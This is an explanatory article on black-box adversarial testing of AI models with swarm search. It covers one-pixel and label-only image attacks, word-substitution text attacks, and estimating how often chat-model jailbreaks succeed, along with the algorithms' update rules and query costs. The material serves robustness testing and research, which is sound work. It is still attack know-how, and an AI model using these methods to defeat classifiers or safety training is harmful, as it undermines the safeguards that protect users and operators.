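# Swarm search without gradients for finding rare failure inputs in AI models

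## What the tester is looking for and what a deployed model reveals

Swarm search is a family of optimisation methods that keep many candidate solutions at once and move each one according to the positions and scores of the others. Examples include particle swarm optimisation, the artificial bee colony and the firefly algorithm. Testers can use these methods to look for inputs that make an AI model fail. The methods need only the model's outputs, so they suit a deployed model whose owner does not release its internals.

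Suppose a tester, with the owner's permission, uploads a photograph of a dog to an image classifier through a web interface. The interface returns a list of labels with a probability for each, such as dog 0.92 and cat 0.05. The tester wants to find a change so small that a person would still see a dog, but the classifier would rank another label first. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) limited the change to recolouring a single pixel.

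A *failure input* is an input on which the model does what the tester has defined as a failure. In this experiment, it is a photograph of a dog that gets another top label. The *search space* is the set of inputs that the search may try. Five numbers describe a one-pixel change (two coordinates and three colour values), so a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has about 17 billion one-pixel variants. Each input sent to the model is a *query*, and the *query budget* is the number of queries the tester may send. Nobody can query 17 billion images, so the search needs a *fitness score* to guide it, a number meant to grow as an input gets closer to failure. Su and colleagues used the probability the model gave to the wrong label they were aiming for.

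The *population* is the set of candidates that a search keeps at one time. Su and colleagues used a population of 400. In each of up to 100 rounds, they made 400 new candidates by combining old ones, queried the model on all of them, and kept a new candidate only if it scored better than the old one it competed with. On three networks for small images, a success took between 12,400 and 20,000 queries on average, roughly a millionth of the search space.

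Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of test cases for which the search finds at least one failure input within its budget. Su and colleagues reached 64% to 73% on a test set that included rotated, blurred and otherwise altered photographs. On the standard photographs that the networks had originally classified correctly, the rate was 23% to 35%. Their algorithm, differential evolution, is related to swarm search but isn't a form of it, because it compares candidates with possible replacements instead of moving the candidates. The task is set up the same way for both.

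### Three levels of access

*Black-box access* means that the tester can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see weights or gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides black-box attacks on classifiers by whether the model returns scores or only its final label. Chat models return text, which is a third case.

When a model returns probabilities, each query shows how much a change moved the score, even if the label stays the same. If one change lowers "dog" from 0.92 to 0.88 and another lowers it to 0.61, the second is more promising. Many commercial classifiers return scores only for their top few labels, which gives the tester less than full probabilities but more than a label alone. Researchers have mostly neglected this middle case. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found only one that explicitly addressed it.

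When the interface returns only a label, nearly all small changes to an input look alike, because the label stays "dog" until it flips. A search can recover a graded score in at least two ways. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, started from a large change that had already flipped the label, then shrank it while keeping the label flipped, so the size of the remaining change served as the score. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, added random noise to many copies of a candidate input and measured how often the copies received the wanted label. A candidate near the edge of the wanted region loses the label under noise more often than one deep inside it. The drawback is that each score takes one query per noisy copy.

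Ilyas and colleagues also measured how much harder attacks become when information is missing. They attacked one classifier under three kinds of feedback, each time trying to make it output a specific wrong label chosen at random.

| What the classifier returned | Attack success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
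| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

At the quoted price of $2.40 per thousand queries for a commercial image service, the median label-only attack costs about $6,500 per image. Later methods need far fewer queries. According to NIST, recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000, though *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that label-only attacks need up to tens of thousands. These figures are not all directly comparable, because causing one particular wrong label is harder than causing any wrong label. Extra feedback helps only if the algorithm uses it well. Suya and colleagues' new attack, which used the top label's score, easily beat the earlier attack of that kind but did worse than an existing attack that used only labels.

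A chat model returns text, and a *judge* (a program or a second model) decides whether the text counts as a failure. The result is a yes or a no, much as in the label-only case. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, the word pieces that make up a model's reply. The probability that the reply starts with a given word, for example, can then guide the search, as long as the interface returns it.

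In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested the models on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned token probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens at a time. Access has shrunk among the leading closed models. According to Hsiao's *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which lists availability for models released up to March 2026, Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities, and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave twenty, but GPT-5.4 gives at most five, and only in some configurations.

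A tester who sees only text can still send the same input repeatedly and count the failures, because chat models normally draw their replies at random. The fraction of replies that fail is an estimate of what Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to a fixed input shows a given behaviour. They found that many inputs have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, below 0.01. This held even for *jailbreaks*, inputs meant to make a chat model give an answer that its safety training should make it refuse. An input that hasn't yet produced a failure may therefore produce one if the tester sends it more times.

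The count does not have to be exact. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) used up to 16 samples per input to estimate the missing token probabilities, arguing that the estimates only had to rank the cases in roughly the right order. A search that only compares candidates can tolerate the same imprecision. But 16 samples are often too few for rare behaviours. An input with an elicitation probability of 1% produces no failure in 16 samples about 85% of the time, and then it scores the same as an input that never fails.

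### What a gradient attack does

A *gradient attack* uses the derivative of the model's loss with respect to its input. The loss measures how far the model's output is from a given answer, such as "dog". Software that has the model's weights can compute the derivative for every pixel in one backward pass through the network. The derivatives show which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make "dog" less likely, and the attack changes the image slightly in that direction. Projected gradient descent, a standard version, repeats this step many times and brings the image back inside the search space after each one.

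The backward pass uses the weights of every layer, so a tester with black-box access cannot run it on the model under test. The tester can instead train or borrow a substitute model, attack it, and send the resulting images to the target. Suya and colleagues note that, for classifiers in general, how well this works depends on how similar the two models are. Ilyas and colleagues note that the method is especially unreliable when the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

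The other way out is to estimate the gradient from queries. Nudging each colour value of a 32-by-32 photograph in turn would take more than 3,000 queries for a single gradient. Ilyas and colleagues saved most of that cost by adding random noise to the whole image at once. They computed

g ≈ (1/σn) · Σ F(x + σδᵢ) · δᵢ

where x is the image, each δᵢ is one of n random noise patterns, σ sets the strength of the noise and F is the score that the model returns. Patterns that raise the score get more weight, so their average points roughly uphill. The 11,550 queries in the table come from this method. It needs no more access than swarm search does, which makes it a direct competitor.

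### Two meanings of "rare"

A tester who asks for rare failures may mean failures with a low *failure fraction* or a low *failure rate*. The failure fraction is the share of the search space that consists of failure inputs. Search difficulty depends on this fraction and on how well the fitness score guides the search toward failures. The failure rate is the probability of failure when inputs come from a stated distribution of use, such as next month's uploads, so it reflects how often users encounter failures.

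*Random search* draws candidates independently, without using earlier scores. If the failure fraction is p, N draws find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of tries allowed. In a comparison run, Su and colleagues flipped the label of 49.7% of photographs on one network by recolouring pixels at random. Their paper gives the number of tries per photograph as 100 in one sentence and suggests 80,000 in another. The median photograph would have a failure fraction of about 0.7% if the number was 100, or about nine in a million if it was 80,000.

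The one-pixel photographs are easy to find by search but almost never occur in use. Someone has to make them on purpose, unless dust or a dead sensor pixel happens to produce the right colour in the right spot. Theory suggests that altered images of this general sort will always exist. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) summarises proofs that, as inputs gain dimensions, almost every input comes to have a misread neighbour very close by. The proofs require only mild conditions, mainly that the input's label covers less than half of the space of possible inputs. They show that a failure input exists nearby, but not how many there are or how often a user would send one.

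A failure can also affect very few inputs but occur often in use. Suppose a parcel-sorting model reads five-digit codes and gets exactly one of the 100,000 wrong, while it reads all the others correctly and with full confidence. Testing 10,000 random codes has less than a 10% chance of finding the bad one, and a swarm would do no better because the model's outputs on neighbouring codes don't show where the failure is. But if the code belongs to a warehouse that receives 3% of all parcels, a random sample of 100 real parcels would contain it with a probability of 95%, so sampling ordinary traffic is the right way to find this failure.

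Some researchers have argued that the failure rate is the better target. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) uses the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. It argues that most applications tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of a violation is below a threshold rather than prove that no violation exists. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) similarly defines a network as robust if it behaves properly with a probability of at least 1 − ε on the inputs it actually encounters.

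This works well for accidents and less well for adversaries, who choose their inputs and have no reason to follow the usual distribution. Scale also matters because, as Jones and colleagues point out, evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed chat models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries would probably not show up in a test of 1,000 but would happen about a thousand times in every billion. Estimating such a rate is a different task from finding one example, and it needs a sample from real or realistic use.

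### Local optima and the case for a population

The simplest way to use a fitness score is to climb. The tester changes the candidate slightly, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. Suppose a dark pixel near the ear in the dog photograph raises "cat" from 0.05 to 0.30, and any small change to its position or colour lowers it. The climb stops there, even though a bright pixel by the muzzle would raise "cat" to 0.60 and flip the label. The pixel by the ear is a *local optimum*, a candidate that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere.

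A population starts in many places, so some members may begin on the slope that leads to the muzzle. If they share their scores, the rest of the population can move toward them. Su and colleagues give this spread as one reason for choosing a population method, which they expected to get stuck in local optima less often than greedy search.

Sharing information can also cause *premature convergence*, where the population gathers in one region before it has found a failure or the best region. A population also uses many queries per round. With 400 candidates, 10,000 queries allow 25 rounds, while a single climber could use them to take 10,000 steps, or to make 100 fresh starts of 100 steps each. Those fresh starts would also cover many regions, without any communication. The case for a swarm therefore depends on whether what one candidate has learned about the model is useful to another.

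Swarm methods are older than most of the models they are now used to test. James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced particle swarm optimisation in 1995, after work on simulating flocks of birds. Derviş Karaboğa proposed the artificial bee colony in 2005, and Xin-She Yang's firefly algorithm followed in 2008. Their inventors designed all three as general-purpose optimisers, not as tools for finding faults in neural networks. A tester needs to know whether they find rare failures that random search, repeated hill climbs and gradient attacks miss with the same number of queries.

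## Defining the search space and the score

Before running any of these algorithms, a tester has to decide which inputs the search may try and how to score them. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library that builds every attack on a language model from four parts. A transformation makes altered versions of an input, constraints remove the versions that break the tester's rules, a goal function determines whether the model's output is a failure, and a search method selects what to try next. Particle swarm optimisation is only a search method, so the tester has to supply the other three parts, and those choices can affect the result more than the algorithm does.

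### Images: a bound and a weight

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, let the search change all of them, each by at most ε in either direction. The search tries to maximise

L(δ) = −log p(x + δ) − α‖δ‖²

where x is the original photograph, δ is the list of changes, p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes and α is a weight. The first term grows as the classifier loses confidence in the right answer. It is 0.08 when "dog" has a probability of 0.92, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.3 at 0.1. The second term penalises large changes.

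The bound ε helps define a failure because it determines which changes are small enough to count. An ε of 0.1 lets each colour value change by about 25 on its 0–255 scale. With α at 0.1, the same genetic algorithm, which recombines and randomly alters a population of candidates, succeeded in 3% of attacks at ε = 0.01, 61% at 0.1 and 97% at 0.2. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the bound.

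The weight α sets how heavily the score penalises larger changes to the image. Changing every colour value by 0.05 gives a squared size of about 7.7. With α at 0.1 the penalty is 0.77, roughly what the score gains when the probability of "dog" falls from 0.92 to 0.43. With α at 100 the penalty is 768, which is too large for any probability a classifier normally returns to offset. The search can then raise its score most easily by shrinking the change, which takes it back towards the original photograph. In Zarzecki and Arabas's tests at ε = 0.1, the genetic algorithm succeeded in 82% of attacks with α at 1 and 34% with α at 100.

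Removing the penalty altogether did even worse, at 25%. Zarzecki and Arabas think that a moderate weight moves the population towards compact changes that also flip the label. Their results leave some doubt about this, because with α at zero, every success on the small photographs came at the first step they counted, so the search added no successes to those of its random starting candidates. That is odd, because the score still rewarded a lower probability for the correct class.

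They also argue that this score has many local optima, which would favour a population-based search. Their evidence is a greedy search that brightened random pixels until the label flipped, then trimmed the change. Different random seeds ended at different changes. But the search stopped as soon as it had a flip, so this could happen even if the score had a single peak. The experiment shows that there are many ways to flip a label, but it doesn't show that hill climbs get trapped.

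### Text: lists of substitutes

Nobody can make a word 2% brighter, so a tester who attacks text usually fixes a list of substitutes for each word. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, count the possible alterations. If a text has W words with T substitutes each, every word has T + 1 options including itself, so there are

(T + 1)^W − 1

altered texts, leaving out the original. For a sentence of 20 words with five substitutes each, this is 6^20 − 1, or about 3.7 × 10^15. At a thousand queries a second, trying them all would take about 116,000 years. For the score, Yoo and colleagues used 1 minus the probability of the correct class.

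Constraints then remove altered texts that are ungrammatical or too far from the original in meaning. They matter because changing a single word can change the right answer. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that guesses the gender of the person in a text. If the search changes "she" to "he", the model ought to change its answer, so the change isn't a failure. By contrast, Morris and colleagues show a film comment in which replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changed the model's output from 99% positive to 100% negative. This is a real failure, since the comment still praises the actor.

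The choice of substitutes and constraints strongly affects how often a search succeeds. Yoo and colleagues ran the same greedy search against one model on Yelp reviews, using three different search spaces, and it succeeded on 40%, 63% and 93% of the reviews. They complain that papers proposing a new search algorithm often also change the search space, which makes it impossible to tell what caused an improvement.

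### Choices among categories

In some search spaces, each candidate is a set of choices from lists. A test scenario for a driving model, for example, might combine a kind of weather, a type of road and a time of day. If a search rule moves a candidate halfway between two kinds of weather, the result depends on how the tester numbered them. If clear is 1, rain 2, fog 3 and snow 4, halfway from clear to fog is rain. If the numbers follow alphabetical order, fog is 2 and the halfway point is 1.5, which doesn't correspond to any weather. *Using Artificial Intelligence Models in System Identification* (2013) makes the same point with ink colours and compass directions: we can't say which of two candidates is closer to a third until someone defines distance and velocity for such options.

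The usual repair is to count the options on which two candidates differ, and to copy options instead of averaging them. In the ordinary firefly algorithm, candidates move towards better-scoring ones, and the pull weakens with distance. Bechir, José-García and colleagues (2026), in *A Firefly Algorithm for Mixed-Variable Optimization Based on Hybrid Distance Modeling*, turn the strength of the pull into a probability,

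β = exp(−γr²)

where γ sets how fast the pull fades and r is the distance. If every variable is a category, r is simply the share of options that differ. For each option that differs, the candidate copies the better candidate's choice with probability β. With γ at 1, a candidate that differs on half its options copies each of those with probability 0.78, and one that differs on all of them copies each with probability 0.37. A separate step swaps in options at random, because copying alone can never introduce an option that no candidate already has.

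Zang and colleagues adapted particle swarm optimisation to text in a similar way. Each candidate is a sentence that can copy words from its own best version so far and from the best version found by any candidate. The velocity, a speed and direction in the original algorithm, becomes a probability of changing each word. Random substitutions bring in new words, but they become less likely as more words differ from the original sentence, and they stop once half do.

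*Exact Markov Chain-based Runtime Analysis of a Discrete Particle Swarm Optimization Algorithm* (Mühlenthaler, Raß and colleagues, 2019) requires even less structure. Its particles need only a list of neighbours for each candidate, such as all candidates one change away. In each round, a particle takes one step towards its own best candidate, one step towards the swarm's best candidate, or one random step. *Let the Bees Find the Weak Spots* (Liu, Hou and Sui, 2025) drops copying. Its bee-colony search takes a well-scoring candidate and replaces or adds one option at random.

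### When the score is flat

Suppose the score is 1 for a failure and 0 for everything else. The parcel-sorting model with its one misread code comes close to this. Theorists call such a problem a needle in a haystack. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, reports the exact limit, which Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved. If one input out of |S| is the failure and it could be any of them, the best possible black-box algorithm needs

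(|S| + 1)/2

queries on average. Trying the inputs in random order, without repeats, already achieves this. Each unsuccessful query rules out one input and gives no information about the rest, so there is nothing for a cleverer algorithm to use. As *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out, the limit applies to every hill climber, evolutionary algorithm and ant-colony search. It applies to swarms for the same reason.

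A search that never repeats an input needs fewer queries on average than random search, which can draw the same input twice, but the saving nearly disappears when there are many failures. If only one of |S| inputs fails, random search needs |S| queries on average to find it. For a search without repeats, Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average for n failures among |S| inputs as (|S| + 1)/(n + 1). With one failure among a million inputs, that is about 500,000 queries. With 1,000 failures among a billion inputs, the failure fraction is the same, but the average is 999,001, against a million for random search.

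These averages cover all the places where the failures might be. A tester with good reason to suspect one region can do better by starting there, but the gain then comes from the tester's knowledge of the model.

### A failure fraction of one in a million

Random search needs a million draws on average to find a failure that makes up one millionth of the search space, and about three million for a 95% chance of finding one. Suppose the score has six steps, the sixth being the failure itself, and a random variation of a candidate on one step reaches the next with probability 0.1. The probability of making all six steps in a row is 0.1^6, also one in a million. But a search that keeps its progress needs only ten draws per step on average, or 60 in total. It has a 94% chance of finding the failure within 100 draws, compared with 0.01% for random search.

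The example assumes that the score always shows when a candidate has reached a new step, that every candidate on a step has the same chance of reaching the next, and that the steps lead to the failure. It also assumes the search can restart from the last step it reached. If every unsuccessful draw sent the search back to the beginning, it would need six successes in a row, which takes about 1.1 million draws on average, and almost the whole advantage would be lost.

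When the steps differ in difficulty, the average number of draws is the sum of 1/sᵢ, where sᵢ is the chance of moving up from step i. If five steps have a chance of 0.1 and one has a chance of 0.001, the average is 1,050 draws, 1,000 of them on the hard step. This is called the fitness level method. Multilevel splitting, a way of estimating rare probabilities, also breaks a rare event into steps. For a binary particle swarm, Mühlenthaler and colleagues quote a bound that adds a term of order mn log n to the sum, for m levels and n bits, because the swarm may have to gather around each new best before it improves again. The bound is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that a swarm is slower.

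An analysis of a single particle shows that a search can take far longer if it strays too often from its best candidate. The particle searched for a hidden string of n bits, scored by the number of correct bits. The expected time grew like n log n if the particle stepped towards its best candidate with a probability above one half and otherwise moved at random, but it grew exponentially if that probability was below one half.

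In the six-step example, most of the improvement over random search comes from the score. The search needs only one candidate and a record of its best score, not a population. A swarm of 400 would use more queries in its first round than the single candidate needs on average for the whole search.

Doerr's survey lets us change the score while keeping the search space fixed. A row of 20 on-off switches has 1,048,576 settings. If only one of them is a failure, the failure fraction is again about one in a million.

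| What the score shows | Queries needed to reach the failure |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the search hits the failure | 524,288 on average, at best |
| How many switches are right | 21 at most |
| How many are right before the first wrong one | About 11 on average |
| Exactly which switches are right | 2 at most |

When the score is the count of correct switches, the tester flips one switch at a time and keeps each flip that raises the score. The third score is so efficient because the tester knows the order of the switches and can go straight to the first wrong one. Real scores are seldom this clean, but no choice of algorithm could come close to closing the gap between the first two rows.

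A score can also guide the search most of the way and then go flat. Doerr describes "jump" functions, which count the correct bits in an n-bit string but return zero for everything within a chosen distance ℓ of the target, except the target itself. A simple evolutionary algorithm needs on the order of n^(ℓ+1) queries, most of them to get from the edge of this flat region to the target. A tester could see the same pattern in a model whose confidence falls steadily and then stops responding to further changes in the input.

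### Misleading scores

A score that leads the search away from the failure can be worse than a flat one. Suppose the failure occurs only when all 20 switches are on, but everywhere else the score rises with each switch that is off. A hill climber that changes one switch at a time will turn them all off and stay there, as far from the failure as possible. Random search would still find the failure after about a million draws. Sharing information would make the problem worse for a swarm, because its members would tend to follow the best-scoring ones in the wrong direction. The penalty of α = 100 has a similar effect on images, since the score is often highest close to the original photograph.

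Milder cases are easy to create by accident. Both the image score and the text score above depend on the probability of the correct class, while the failure depends on which class ranks first. Suppose one altered photograph of a dog gets 0.51 for "dog" and 0.49 for "cat", and another gets 0.40 for "dog" and 0.10 for each of six other labels. The second scores higher because its probability for "dog" is lower, but the first is much closer to being misclassified, since "dog" leads by 0.02 instead of 0.30. Scoring by the gap between the correct class and the most probable wrong class avoids this problem, if the interface returns both probabilities. The problem doesn't arise when there are only two classes.

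A tester who already has one failure input can check the score with little compute by undoing the input's changes one at a time, in several different orders, and recording the score after each step. If the score falls gradually as the input returns to its ordinary form, a search can use it as a guide toward the failure. If the score rises, or drops to its ordinary value as soon as the first change is undone, the tester should change the score before using the budget on a better algorithm. Other failures may be unlike the known one, so the result may not apply to them.

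### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

Under the original no-free-lunch theorem, all search algorithms that never repeat a query perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to inputs. People sometimes leave out the averaging and cite the theorem as proof that no search algorithm is better than any other. Igel and Toussaint explain the sharper version, which gives the exact condition for equal average performance over a smaller set of equally likely problems. The set must be "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling any problem's scores among the inputs always produces a problem in the set.

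Needle problems meet this condition, because shuffling the scores only moves the needle. Igel and Toussaint's formula with n = 1 gives the same (|S| + 1)/2 as the needle theorem.

Most practical problems don't meet this condition. A photograph and a copy with one slightly brighter pixel usually get nearly the same probabilities, and shuffling would destroy that resemblance. Igel and Toussaint show that almost no set of problems chosen at random would meet the condition. This is the weaker of their two arguments, because nobody chooses problems at random, so they go on to summarise a proof that limiting how steeply the score can change between neighbours breaks the condition, if the limit is smaller than the full range of scores.

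Other assumptions of the no-free-lunch theorem fail too. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the theorem doesn't cover algorithms that revisit inputs, as ordinary swarm methods can. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that, on search spaces of real numbers, such results hold only in a few extreme cases. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) concludes that the theorem "can be a poor guide" for optimisation on real, finite machines.

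The theorems rule out the claim that swarms are better in general, but a swarm and a hill climber may still perform differently on an image classifier. One method does better when its way of moving suits the scores that a particular kind of model produces, and a tester can only learn which method that is by comparing them on such models.

### Scores that vary at random

An image classifier normally returns the same probabilities each time it receives the same image, but a chat model's replies to the same prompt can differ, so the share that fail varies from one batch to the next. If the true failure probability is q, the failure rate measured from k replies has a typical error of √(q(1 − q)/k), so halving the error takes four times as many queries.

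The number of queries grows quickly when a search has to rank its candidates. Suppose one input fails 20% of the time and another 30%. With 16 replies each, the 20% input scores higher roughly a quarter of the time, if ties count as half. Getting the order right 95% of the time takes about 100 replies each. For a population of 400, that is 40,000 queries per round, which is more than many testers can run in a whole search. The 60 draws of the six-step example become 960 queries if each score needs 16 replies.

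Choosing the best of many noisy scores adds a further error. If 400 inputs all fail exactly 10% of the time and the tester samples 16 replies from each, there is a 73% chance that at least one input will show six or more failures, an apparent rate of 37.5% or higher. A particle swarm that stores this as its best result will pull the other candidates towards an input that is no better than they are, and it may do so for many rounds because the lucky score is hard to beat. The tester can reduce this problem by sampling each apparent winner again and using only the new replies to decide whether it replaces the stored best. This requires far fewer replies than sampling every candidate more heavily.

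Search methods often return to an input they have already tried, and Morris and colleagues found that storing the model's outputs made one genetic algorithm five times faster. If the model's outputs are fixed, this saves queries without changing the score. If replies vary randomly, a stored score may be too high or too low by chance, so it is better to store the number of replies and failures and add to both whenever the search returns to that input. More replies won't correct a judge that misreads the same kind of answer every time.

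## How particle swarm, bee-colony and firefly searches move

To compare the three algorithms, suppose a tester can alter the dog photograph by rotating it and darkening it, each on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the most the search space allows). A candidate is then a pair of numbers (rotation, darkening). The candidate x = (0, 0.4) is upright and somewhat dark. Another candidate, at (0.6, 0.8), is rotated and darker, and has a higher fitness score. The algorithms differ in how they use the second candidate to move the first.

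### Particle swarm optimisation

Researchers call a candidate in this method a particle. Besides its position x, a particle has a velocity v, which is the change in position that it made in the previous round. The program also stores the particle's own best p, the highest-scoring position it has visited so far, and looks up l, the highest-scoring position that any of its neighbours has visited. Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022), in *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, give the standard rule for the next move:

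v′ = wv + c₁a⊙(p − x) + c₂b⊙(l − x)

x′ = x + v′

The inertia weight w sets how much of the old velocity carries over. The coefficient c₁ sets the pull towards the particle's own best position, and c₂ sets the pull towards its neighbours' best position. For every particle in every round, the program draws new random vectors a and b, with each entry between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors.

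Suppose x has velocity (0.1, 0), its own best point is (0.2, 0.4), and its neighbours' best point is (0.6, 0.8), which is better. With an inertia weight of 0.7, both coefficients at 1.5 and every random entry at 0.5, the new velocity is the sum of three terms.

| Term | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0.7 × (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) |
| Pull to own best | 1.5 × 0.5 × (0.2, 0) | (0.15, 0) |
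| Pull to neighbours' best | 1.5 × 0.5 × (0.6, 0.4) | (0.45, 0.30) |
| New velocity | Sum | (0.67, 0.30) |

The particle moves to (0.67, 0.70), which is past the better point in rotation but short of it in darkness. If it finds nothing better there and the random entries stay at 0.5, it moves on to (0.73, 0.76) and then back to (0.28, 0.56). It is circling the midpoint between the two best points, so it keeps trying positions around and between them.

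With other random numbers, the first step could have ended anywhere in a rectangle from (0.07, 0.4) to (1.27, 1). Part of that rectangle lies outside the search space, so the tester needs a rule for points that land there, such as moving them back to the edge. The sides of the rectangle run parallel to the axes because each coordinate gets its own random factor. The search therefore depends on which quantities the tester chose as coordinates. A 2011 version avoids this dependence by drawing a random point from a ball, here with its centre at (0.2, 0.5) and a radius of 0.22, and then adding the inertia term.

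The tester also chooses which particles count as neighbours. In a fully connected swarm, all particles are neighbours, so a new best position pulls on the whole swarm at once. In a ring, each particle has two neighbours. If the ring has 40 particles, a new best position takes at least 20 rounds to influence the particle on the opposite side, and it does so only if the particles in between improve their own bests. This delay gives different parts of the swarm time to search different regions.

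### The artificial bee colony

The artificial bee colony algorithm stores a set of candidates, called food sources. Each "bee" is one trial of a new position near a source. In the version that Karaboga and Basturk (2008) tested in *On the performance of artificial bee colony (ABC) algorithm*, half of the bees are employed bees, one at each source. The other half, the onlookers, are further trials, mostly at sources with high scores.

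A trial changes a single coordinate. Ampellio and Vassio (2014), in *A hybrid swarm-based algorithm for single-objective optimization problems involving high-cost analyses*, write the rule as

uᵢ = xᵢ + φ(xᵢ − yᵢ)

where i is a coordinate chosen at random, y is another source chosen at random (the partner), φ is a random number between −1 and 1, and u is the trial position. All other coordinates stay as they were. Suppose the program picks the first coordinate, takes (0.6, 0.8) as the partner and draws φ = −0.5. The new first coordinate is 0 − 0.5 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.3, so the program tries (0.3, 0.4). If that position scores higher than x, it replaces x. Otherwise x stays and its count of failed trials goes up by one.

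Had φ been +0.5, the trial would have been at −0.3, away from the partner and outside the search space. φ is positive as often as it is negative, so half of the trials move away from the partner, although Lones (2019), in *Mitigating Metaphors*, a guide that restates such algorithms in neutral terms, describes the trial as a move towards another candidate. The rule also ignores the partner's score. The partner's position only limits the step length, because a trial can never move further than the gap between the two sources in that coordinate. These gaps narrow as the sources gather, so the steps shrink without the tester adjusting them.

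The program assigns onlookers by lottery. Source i wins each draw with probability

Pᵢ = Fᵢ / ΣFₖ

where Fᵢ is its score and the sum runs over all sources. Scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 give chances of 10%, 30% and 60%. Scores of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 give chances of 33.0%, 33.3% and 33.7%, so the onlookers barely favour the best source. Ampellio and Vassio repair this by rescaling the scores so that the worst source gets 0 and the best gets 1. The chances in the second case would then be 0, one third and two thirds. They go further and replace the lottery with fixed quotas, which saves queries in small colonies.

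When a source has failed a set number of times, which the algorithm's users call the "limit", the program drops it and draws a new one at random. *Honeybees-inspired heuristic algorithms for numerical optimisation* (2015) gives the formula for each coordinate,

xᵢ = minᵢ + ρ(maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of the allowed range and ρ is a random number, normally between 0 and 1. Karaboga and Basturk allow at most one such replacement per round. A source that sits on the best possible position can't improve either, so it too will reach the limit. The program therefore keeps a separate record of the best position it has found.

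### The firefly algorithm

In the firefly algorithm, a candidate moves towards every candidate that scores higher, and nearer ones pull harder. Yang (2009), in *Firefly Algorithms for Multimodal Optimization*, gives the rule for a move towards a better candidate y as

x′ = x + β₀ exp(−γr²)(y − x) + α(ε − ½)

where r is the distance between x and y, γ again sets how fast the pull fades and β₀ is its strength at zero distance. The last term is noise. Each entry of ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and α sets the size of the noise (it has nothing to do with the penalty weight α in the image score). Subtracting the half makes upward and downward noise equally likely. The restatement by Camacho-Villalón and colleagues leaves the half out, so a tester who copied it would push every candidate towards higher values in every coordinate.

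In the example, r² = 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. With β₀ and γ both at 1 and no noise, the strength is exp(−0.52), or about 0.59, so the candidate moves 59% of the way to the better point and arrives at about (0.36, 0.64). If γ were 0, the strength would be 1 at any distance, and the candidate would land on the better point. If γ were 10, the strength would be 0.0055, and the candidate would hardly move.

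If several candidates score higher than x, it moves towards each in turn, starting each move where the last one ended. The best candidate makes only a random step, because no other candidate scores higher. Under Yang's original rule, a candidate keeps its new position even if its score has fallen. *Why the Firefly Algorithm Works?* (Yang and He, 2018) uses a stricter version that keeps the new position only if it is better.

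### Queries per round

A particle swarm uses one query per particle per round, because the program already has the scores of the stored bests. A bee colony uses two queries per source per round, plus one whenever it replaces a source. The size given in a bee-colony paper may refer to bees or to sources, so it is worth checking which. For example, Karaboga and Basturk's colony of 100 bees has only 50 sources. They count 1,000 rounds as 100,000 evaluations, leaving out the 50 starting positions and up to 1,000 random replacements, which together add at most about 1%.

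The number of queries in a firefly search depends heavily on how the programmer wrote the loop. Forty candidates form 780 pairs, and the worse member of each pair moves towards the better one, so a round contains about 780 moves. Yang's outline of the program scores candidates inside the loop over pairs, so it makes a query after every move. Yet Yang reports about 400 evaluations for 40 fireflies over ten rounds, which fits one query per candidate per round. *A comprehensive review of firefly algorithms* (Fister, Fister and colleagues, 2013), which Yang co-wrote, also describes scoring the population once per round.

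The table shows what this means for a population of 40 and a budget of 10,000 queries, including the 40 used to score the starting positions.

| Search | Queries per round | Full rounds in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 40 | 249 |
| Bee colony | 80 or 81 | 122 to 124 |
| Firefly, scoring each candidate after all its moves | 40 | 249 |
| Firefly, scoring after every move | About 780 | 12 |

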